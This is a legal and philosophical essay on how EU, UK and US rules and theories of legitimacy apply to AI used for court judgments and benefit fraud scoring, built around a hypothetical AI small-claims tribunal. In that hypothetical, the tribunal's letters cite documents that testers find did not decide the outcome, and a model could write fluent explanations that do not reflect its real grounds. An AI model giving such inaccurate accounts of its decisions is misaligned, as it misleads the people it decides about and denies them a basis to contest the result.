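The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) classify software as high-risk if it drafts judgments, even for small claims, or picks out precedents by analysing the facts of a case. Keyword search of past judgments is not high-risk. Neither is transcription, although the Commission acknowledges that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. The high-risk rules therefore do not protect a witness whose strong accent causes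 transcription errors.

The draft also leaves out software that arranges evidence into a timeline, provided it does not analyse or evaluate the material. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a timeline, like a summary, could omit the two lines about the claimant's violent partner. A more sensible exemption from the high-risk duties covers tools that compare a judge's finished draft with the file and point out facts the judge has not addressed, provided they leave the judge to decide what those facts mean. Such a tool might have found the two lines about the partner.

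The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had warned in *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) that the AI Act could have loopholes in practice without further guidance on classification.

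A benefits department's fraud model is high-risk under the Act if holding up a suspicious claim counts as evaluating eligibility, which seems likely. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare a decision for an agent, but the exemption doesn't cover this model because it profiles people by giving them fraud scores.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already on the market or in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court that installs drafting software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk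 rules apply.

Some duties are already in force. Since 2 August 2026, people have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), so a benefits office has to make clear that its chatbot is an AI system.

### Reasons for one person's decision

If the claimant lives in an EU country, Article 22 of the GDPR gives her a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An agency could try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

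The EU Court of Justice made this harder in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the bank, which could not explain how the agency had calculated the score.

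For the fraud model, the ruling matters most in the first few minutes. If a rule freezes the payment as soon as the score passes the threshold, no agent has yet looked at the file, and a fortnight without rent money is surely a serious effect. It is less clear whether the ruling covers the later refusal, because an agent makes it. If agents release 86% of the payments the model holds up, the department can show that they don't simply follow the score in general. But a claimant whose agent spent ten seconds on her file would find it hard to prove that this agent did.

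The Court gave more detail on what an explanation must contain in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in intelligible terms, how her data had actually been used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might suffice. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation case by case. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to learn the weights behind his COMPAS score.

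Describing what would have changed the outcome is useful, but an agency can do it badly if it varies only one fact at a time. Suppose the model gives the claimant 85 points, and the department holds payments for scores above 50. Her new bank account contributes 30 points and her lack of a benefit history another 30. Changing either fact alone would still leave her at 55, so the department could truthfully tell her that neither made the difference. Changing both would bring her down to 25. The department has to test facts in combination to give her something she can answer.

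Article 22 of the GDPR usually does not apply when a human makes the decision with AI's help, but the AI Act fills part of the gap. Under its Article 86, a person can demand a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that these limits, and the overlap with the GDPR, may leave the new right with little practical effect.

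The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not be usable yet. Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium) told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) that it would apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the section that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A department could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and a court may have to decide.

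Laws older than the AI Act already require judges to give reasons. The European Court of Human Rights requires a judgment to address the arguments that could determine the outcome, so a judge who ignored the claimant's account of her partner might breach her right to a fair trial, whatever software the judge used. However, she might not learn about the software. The AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, which probably describes most judgments. In England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue, but the guidance does not generally oblige them to describe their preparatory work.

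### A chance to contest it

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision when an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent. A public agency will more often rely on a statute, and then the GDPR requires only that the statute contain suitable safeguards. The quality of a claimant's hearing therefore depends on her national parliament. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 to permit most fully automated decisions, provided that people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

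The AI Act adds a duty to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, a protection that residents in SyRI's register never had. People affected by these decisions can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives them no new way to overturn a decision, so they still need an ordinary appeal. The Council of Europe's treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it, requires them to make enough information available for people to contest decisions that AI has substantially informed.

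The EU's rule on automation in out-of-court consumer disputes is better drafted. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the EU amended its directive on these disputes in 2025. Parties must now be told when a dispute body uses automated means, and they may ask for a human to review the outcome. The rule covers any automation, whether or not it counts as AI. A similar rule for benefits would have covered even Robodebt's simple arithmetic.

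### The public's say

*Article 27*, in the European Commission's published text, will require a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most Annex III systems. The assessment describes how and for how long the body will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong. The body must send the results to the regulator, but no step requires it to speak to claimants.

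Participation appears only in *Recital 96*, on the same European Commission site, which notes that public bodies "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duty. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the Act would have required most users of high-risk systems to involve such representatives as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies, but that duty was dropped in negotiations with national governments.

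Others have tried to restore it through the way bodies carry out the assessment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, argues that a meaningful assessment must include deliberation with affected groups. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, calls their engagement essential and has asked for a public consultation on the questionnaire that agencies will fill in. These groups could also help with the assessment itself. FRA's interviews found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, and people affected by these systems, such as a claimant who has waited three weeks for her money, could describe risks they have experienced.

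The Omnibus lets agencies reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires. This could help slightly, even though it looks like a dilution, because the GDPR obliges an organisation to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which is stronger than "could involve". But the organisation is the first to judge whether consultation is appropriate, and organisations with the most to hide are the least likely to decide that it is.

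American guidance has become weaker in the same respect. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, though scholars still cite the earlier memorandum for its consultation duties and Abiri describes it as the rule now in force. Agencies must still test high-impact systems, assess their effects, monitor them, keep humans in charge and offer a route to human review. They must also take feedback from users and the public where appropriate. But they no longer have the earlier duties to consult affected communities in particular, to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, and in many cases to let people opt out. Neither memorandum governs courts.

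The Council of Europe's treaty has the provision closest to Habermas's conditions. States are to seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion, as appropriate. The provision covers whether to use a system at all, but a breach would be very difficult to prove. UNESCO's guidelines recommend participatory design, but the recommendation does not bind courts.

Canada's Federal Court has gone furthest by promising not to use AI, and automated decision-making tools in particular, in its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. The promise is short and applies only to the court itself, which could withdraw it. But it commits the court to consulting the public before deciding to use AI, which Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted and the AI Act does not require.

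So the rules protect an individual's challenge better than the public's say over whether and how an agency uses a system, but the advantage is smaller than it looks because much of the individual's protection is late or narrow. This is partly because of the legislation's aims. Mantelero (2025) describes how EU lawmakers moved from an approach centred on whether AI is acceptable to the communities where it will operate to one based mainly on risk. Individual rights also suit courts, which are used to deciding whether one person received an explanation. It is harder to decide whether an agency has listened to enough people.

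Public participation is harder to arrange for decisions about AI, but it is still possible. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in most of Europe a right to take part in decisions about projects such as power stations and waste sites early on, "when all options are open", and to go to court if the authority leaves them out. No one has shown why the public should have less say over a model that scores a million claimants than over an incinerator.

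### Who may authorise a system, and who can change it

The Commission's draft guidelines stress that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. The AI Act sets conditions on that use, but another law has to permit it. Article 22 of the GDPR likewise requires an agency to have a statute authorizing fully automated decisions if it has no contract or consent to rely on. But the statute need not mention a threshold or the comparison of harms used to set it.

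*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the impact assessment is a minimum which states may exceed. It also argues that a public authority's decision not to use AI falls outside EU law, so companies that sell such systems could not use EU law to challenge it. If this is right, a city council could make approval of an AI system depend on a vote by benefit recipients, and the supplier would have no grounds for complaint under EU law.

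Revisability depends mostly on officials. A public body must update its impact assessment when the facts in it change, but no article of the Act requires it to reconsider a system because, say, 200 people have won appeals against its results. Robodebt had this failing, and the Act would address it only indirectly. Equality bodies and similar institutions can obtain a system's documents through the regulator if they need them for their work, and could find a pattern that no single claimant would see.

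### Did parliament's vote already provide participation?

Defenders of these rules can reply that the public has taken part through its elected representatives. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that Parliament passed the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its members also used the negotiations to add a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 150* describes an advisory forum, including businesses, academics and civil society, that helps the Commission apply the Act. Habermas locates the legitimacy of law in public debate and parliamentary procedure, and never suggested that citizens should vote on each piece of software that public institutions use.

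This is a good defence of the AI Act as a law, but it doesn't justify a particular court's drafting tool or a department's fraud model, because the Act authorises neither. Members of the European Parliament voted on the duties of anyone who uses such systems, and their June 2026 vote was largely about when those duties begin. Voters who opposed fraud scores for people who need help paying rent had no occasion to say so in that debate.

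The reply is stronger for a national statute that sets up a specific system, and its strength depends on which choices the statute settles. One test is whether someone who later objects to a choice in the system could have found that choice in the bill. If the bill stated how long the department may hold a payment and how many honest claimants it may delay for each fraud it stops, she could have written to her representative about either figure. The Dutch statute behind SyRI would fail this test because the risk indicators stayed secret.

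Even a detailed bill gives a say only to people whom representatives have a reason to hear. The AI Act leaves consultation optional, but it may be the only chance for people who cannot vote, such as many of the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal, to object before an AI system is put into use.

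## Would another theory of legitimacy do better?

If legitimacy comes from public argument, as Habermas thinks, then giving people who cannot vote a chance to object matters a great deal. Other theorists trace legitimacy to good results, to procedures that settle disputes, to visibly equal treatment, or to principles that everyone could share. A single case shows how much these views differ.

Suppose a court service builds an AI tribunal for claims under £1,000. A customer says that a builder left her shower leaking, and she wants £800 back. Both upload their documents and a statement, and two days later the tribunal announces who won. Neither side can appeal. To test the tribunal, the court service took 1,000 old cases that judges had decided after a hearing, and asked a panel of senior judges to read the files and work out the right results. The original judges' decisions matched the panel's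 in 880 cases, and the AI's matched in 940.

However, the tribunal explains its decisions badly. The customer loses, and her letter lists three documents that supposedly decided the case. But testers have found that removing such documents often doesn't change the result.

### Is it enough to get more cases right?

A theory of legitimacy has to explain why people should obey decisions they dislike. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Scharpf (1998) finds two explanations in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. The input explanation is that the decisions express people's own preferences, and the output explanation is that the decisions serve their common interest.

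The AI tribunal does well on output. If the court service handles 50,000 small claims a year, the tribunal would make about 3,000 fewer mistakes than the judges. Someone who cared only about output would want litigants to help design the tribunal only if that improved the results, and would not need them to agree to it.

Scharpf also argues that seeking wider agreement can prevent any effective solution when interests conflict. If court users spent two years arguing about how well the tribunal should explain itself, judges would make 6,000 more mistakes in that time than the AI would have.

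Scharpf (2009), in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity*, repeats Isaiah Berlin's warning that a test of what people could rationally agree to may justify very intrusive government, especially when unelected courts or agencies apply it. The warning concerns Kant's version of the test. It applies less to Habermas's discourse principle, because he requires an actual argument, and an agency that skipped that argument could not claim anyone's agreement.

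Accuracy alone would not persuade Scharpf to approve of the tribunal. His output criteria include individual rights and an independent judiciary, because government for the people must not abuse minorities. The court service would therefore have to show that neither it nor its supplier could adjust the model to favour, say, large building firms. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds throughput, the quality of the process itself, to input and output, and the tribunal would score badly on it.

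The legal scholars Paolo Cavaliere and Graziella Romeo have applied output legitimacy to algorithms. They hope algorithms can counter populism by checking political promises against data, and they welcome the prospect of policymaking that no longer has to cater to voters' irrational concerns. But they do not think an algorithm's output is trustworthy in itself. In their view, citizens have to be able to understand the issues it handles, parliament has to control which issues those are, and both have to be able to challenge the results.

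Because it may be impossible to trace how a model works, Cavaliere and Romeo want parliament to concentrate on its effects. A committee could examine how often people without lawyers lose, for example, and withdraw the tribunal's powers if the pattern looked wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise an opaque system, and Habermas could welcome it. It helps the customer less, because she has little basis for a challenge if she doesn't know why she lost.

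In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) object that competence does not confer authority. They imagine someone who would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does but still has no right to take it over. In their view, legitimacy concerns why a decision-maker has power, not how accurately it uses that power.

The comparison is a little unfair to the tribunal, because the friend has a prior right to run her own finances, while neither the customer nor the builder has a right to judge their own dispute. Someone else must judge it, and accuracy is a good reason to prefer one candidate to another, but somebody still has to choose the candidate. Stone and Mittelstadt favour democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over such choices. They think both the firm that designs a system and the court that uses it need legitimation.

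Habermas's best reply concerns who decides what a good result is. The panel that tested the tribunal read only files. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 cases, the builder had made a spoken promise that should have changed the result, but it came up only at the hearing and was not in the file. The original judges heard about the promise and decided correctly, but the panel missed it and counted those 50 decisions as mistakes. If the AI made the same mistake as the panel, the judges got 930 cases right and the AI only 890. If anyone had asked a customer who had relied on a builder's word, she might well have spotted this flaw in the test.

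Measuring accuracy also assumes that each case has one right answer. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, considers it a false ideal to hope that AI could perfect legal norms until they provide one right answer in every case. If careful judges would disagree on whether a slow drip makes a shower defective, the AI's agreement with the panel shows only that it shares the panel's opinion.

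### Could an AI procedure settle the dispute?

Even a correct decision is of limited use if the loser keeps fighting it. Luhmann thought legal procedures deal with this problem without having to convince anyone. He set out the idea in a 1969 book, *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("Legitimation through procedure"), and Habermas summarizes it in *Law and Morality*, a pair of lectures at Harvard.

The outcome has to be open at the start, as *Daten in Verfahren*, a German article on data in legal procedures, also stresses. While it is open, the parties commit themselves to particular positions, and the court narrows a quarrel about a ruined bathroom to a claim for £800. The loser's grievance then looks merely personal. She cannot say that everyone is on her side, so she has to adjust her expectations, whether or not she thinks the decision was right. In its review of Luhmann's theory, *Systems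 Theory and Procedure* lists exhausting the parties as one of the functions of procedure.

Luhmann considers participation essential, but mainly because it commits people to the result. In his theory, legitimacy requires only a general assumption that people accept the decision, not consensus.

An AI procedure could do some of this. A statement typed into a form commits the customer to a position much as a spoken one does, and she would be even more isolated at home than in a courtroom. But uploading a few files is unlikely to exhaust her, and she may feel that she never took part. According to *Legitimation durch Verfahren – was bleibt*, a later article on what remains of Luhmann's thesis, people also have to see a procedure as fair before it can legitimate a decision, and the behaviour of the authority's representatives is crucial. The tribunal has no such representatives, but the court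 service could add an official who glances at each decision. The experiments on hurried human reviewers suggest that this might be enough to satisfy many litigants.

Luhmann's strongest argument against Habermas is that courts have to reach a decision. They cannot wait until the losing party is convinced, and more discussion might not convince her. In *Law and Morality*, a paper on the controversy between the two men, Harste (2020) points out that endless discussion tends to drift from its original subject.

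In *Quod Omnes Tangit*, Luhmann (1996) begins a reply to Habermas with the medieval maxim that what concerns everyone requires everyone's approval. Medieval lawyers found it in Roman law, where it applied to guardians who shared a ward. In dealings with outsiders, one guardian's approval was normally enough, because requiring approval from all of them would have hurt business. A rule for a handful of guardians may not extend to millions of citizens.

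Habermas grants that procedures absorb disappointment, but he rejects Luhmann's view that arguments only seem to decide cases and that lawyers need this illusion. He points to the American Critical Legal Studies movement, whose members argued that prejudice and hidden interests often fill the gaps in the law. They could criticise courts for this only by holding them to their own claim to decide rationally, and the criticism would have no basis if reasons had no force.

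Suppose the court service finds that a longer form and a slow progress bar halve the number of complaints about the tribunal, because people who lose feel that their cases were considered thoroughly. Luhmann would have no grounds for calling the decisions any less legitimate, even if the tribunal made them by tossing a coin.

*Systems in Context* (2006) argues that Habermas's and Luhmann's theories converged, so Habermas's legal theory can be read as a normative superstructure built on Luhmann's description of society. It makes sense to use both, at least for the small-claims case, because Luhmann's theory helps predict whether the customer will give up but doesn't help judge whether she has good reason to.

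### Seeing that one has been treated as an equal

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano agrees with Habermas that the customer needs reasons, but he does not base this on what people could agree to. He starts from the fact that people disagree about justice, make mistakes in their moral judgments and tend to misread other people's interests. He argues that institutions must therefore treat people as equals in a way that those people can see. Christiano calls this public equality, and he thinks that only democracy can provide it in lawmaking.

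The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari have applied his theory to machine learning in courts and agencies. Their argument runs like this:

1. Courts and agencies have authority because they serve the aims of a democratic legislature and protect public equality.
2. People can tell whether a decision does this only if it rests on reasons that connect it to democratically made law and to the facts of the case.
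3. Those subject to the decision, and others with a stake in it, must have access to the reasons.
4. A machine-learning model classifies a case by its statistical resemblance to earlier ones, in ways that nobody can fully explain.
5. A decision that such a model determines therefore lacks the right kind of reasons, and the people subject to it could not find them out anyway.

The police may fine a motorist because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and people who drive them often speed. The tribunal may be relying on the same kind of generalization if the customer lost because claims that look like hers usually fail.

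Beckman and colleagues call their requirement publicity and distinguish it from transparency, which gives citizens information about how the government and parliament work so that they can take part in making law. Publicity gives people the reasons for decisions authorities make about them under that law. The court service could publish the tribunal's code, its contract and all its test results, and the customer would still not know why she lost. Conversely, a court may hear a child's case in private and still give the family full reasons.

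Publishing the code would remove only the supplier's secrecy. Even experts could not tell from the model's numerical weights how it reached a decision, and such models also fail in ways that people do not expect. A newer model could write the customer a fluent explanation, but this would not help her check that she had been treated as an equal if the documents it listed had not decided her case.

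The argument allows exceptions. Police officers never explained how they recognised a driver, so using a roadside camera for that step doesn't deprive anyone of an explanation. Small-claims judges do give reasons, so the tribunal takes away an explanation that people used to receive. Beckman and colleagues still accept opaque systems inside institutions that otherwise act publicly and give reasons. Officials must publicly justify their decision to introduce the system, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use one.

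The tribunal could therefore decide the customer's claim first, provided a human judge heard her appeal. But however accurate the tribunal was, it could not hear a benefit claimant's appeal against a government department, because the claimant would be asking it to check an official decision.

Under Christiano's theory, people get an equal say in making law and access to reasons afterwards. The theory does not require litigants to help design the tribunal or people to reach consensus, which is its main advantage over Habermas's theory. Even if people will always disagree about justice, as McCarthy also expects, a state can give them an equal say and show them that it treats them as equals. A judge can also check whether a single letter gives reasons without imagining what everyone could accept.

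Habermas can reply that people cannot see whether they have been treated as equals until they have argued about which differences matter. Suppose the tribunal learns to explain its decisions, and truthfully writes in its letter that it dismisses claims about spoken agreements unless a text message or a witness confirms them. It applies this rule to everybody, but people who find builders through relatives and agree a price on the doorstep will nearly always lose. Parliament can hardly judge whether the rule treats these people as equals until somebody explains how they do business.

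Beckman and colleagues come close to this point when they observe that judges and officials add to the law as they apply it. After 10,000 such decisions, the tribunal would in effect have made a rule of evidence that no legislator had considered.

### Standards that every reasonable person could accept

Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its constitutional basis rests on public reasons, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. The philosopher David Estlund illustrates this by arguing that even if the Pope had a direct line to God, that would not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

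The computer scientist Reuben Binns has extended public reason to algorithms. For Binns, a bank is accountable to a loan applicant if it must justify its decision to her and may face some sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. But she may reject the justification because she distrusts machine learning or thinks it unfair to be judged by other people's behaviour. If the bank's standards always decide the matter, explaining its decisions is a formality, but if hers do, she can veto even an accurate and carefully designed system. Binns therefore argues that the bank must justify the system by standards of evidence and fairness that all reasonable people could accept.

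The court service can partly meet this test, since hardly anyone objects to deciding more cases correctly. Binns thinks an opaque system can sometimes be acceptable, because people sometimes need to know what goal it serves more than how it produced a result. But if the court service could say only that a neural network had made the decision, he thinks people might reject that justification by default. The test also limits the customer's arguments, because she could not demand her money on the ground that homeowners deserve more consideration than tradesmen.

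Public reason requires a great deal of agreement in principle but little participation, because one conscientious official can work out what reasonable people could accept. This has some appeal, since the official can apply the test before the tribunal has harmed anyone, and can do so for people who are too busy or frightened to argue. The result also depends less on who speaks well.

The test is probably not precise enough, though. Rawls intended it for constitutional essentials and thought many political questions fell outside them. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public reasons will often fail to settle the detailed trade-offs in automated systems. Suppose the court service lets the tribunal pass a case to a judge whenever its confidence in the result is below 70%. Raising the threshold to 90% would prevent some mistakes but make many more people wait months for a decision. Reasonable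 people can agree that mistakes and delays are bad and still choose different thresholds.

Binns expects the shared principles to emerge from reflection among equal citizens, and he leaves open what form this should take. Habermas would again insist on actual discussion. An official working alone might decide that people who agree prices on the doorstep are careless and therefore unreasonable. In a discussion, those people could explain that they have never needed a written contract with a cousin's builder.

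### Where the choice of theory changes the verdict

| | Participation | Agreement | AI tribunal without appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output legitimacy | Where it improves results | None needed | Yes, if it is more accurate and respects rights |
| Luhmann | Litigants play their part in the procedure | General acceptance assumed | Yes, if losers accept the result as binding |
| Christiano | Equal say in making law | None needed | No |
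| Binns | Little | On basic standards, in principle | Unclear |
| Habermas | People affected can argue about the rules and their own cases | On reasons, not votes | Not while nobody can test its reasons |

Most of the disagreement disappears if either side can take the case to a human judge who hears it afresh. The judge can correct mistakes, which improves output, and can give reasons that meet the standards of Christiano and Binns. For Luhmann, the appeal is another stage at which the loser may give up. Habermas would want a judge whom the loser could persuade. All this depends on people being able to appeal. If it cost £300 to pursue £800, many would not bother, and for them the AI's decision would be final.

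A much larger difference in accuracy could also change some of the verdicts. Suppose the judges had got only 600 of the 1,000 cases right. Christiano counts both good results and fair procedures as grounds for legitimacy, and Beckman and colleagues do not settle how to weigh accuracy against reasons. Habermas would leave the question to the people affected. They might decide that 340 more correct results were worth a poor explanation, much as the jurors in Manchester and Coventry chose better stroke diagnosis over explanations. But the people affected would need to be able to change that decision if the tribunal turned out worse than expected.

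For a single decision, Christiano's standard is easier to apply than Habermas's and usually leads to the same result. The two differ more over how the tribunal is set up. Suppose parliament authorises the tribunal after an ordinary debate, the tribunal's letters give honest reasons and human judges hear appeals, but nobody has consulted the people who use small-claims courts. Christiano could accept this. Habermas would ask whether anyone could have pointed out that the test ignored spoken promises. If nobody could, parliament would have replaced judges who got 930 cases right with a tribunal that got 890 right, while believing it was halving mistakes.
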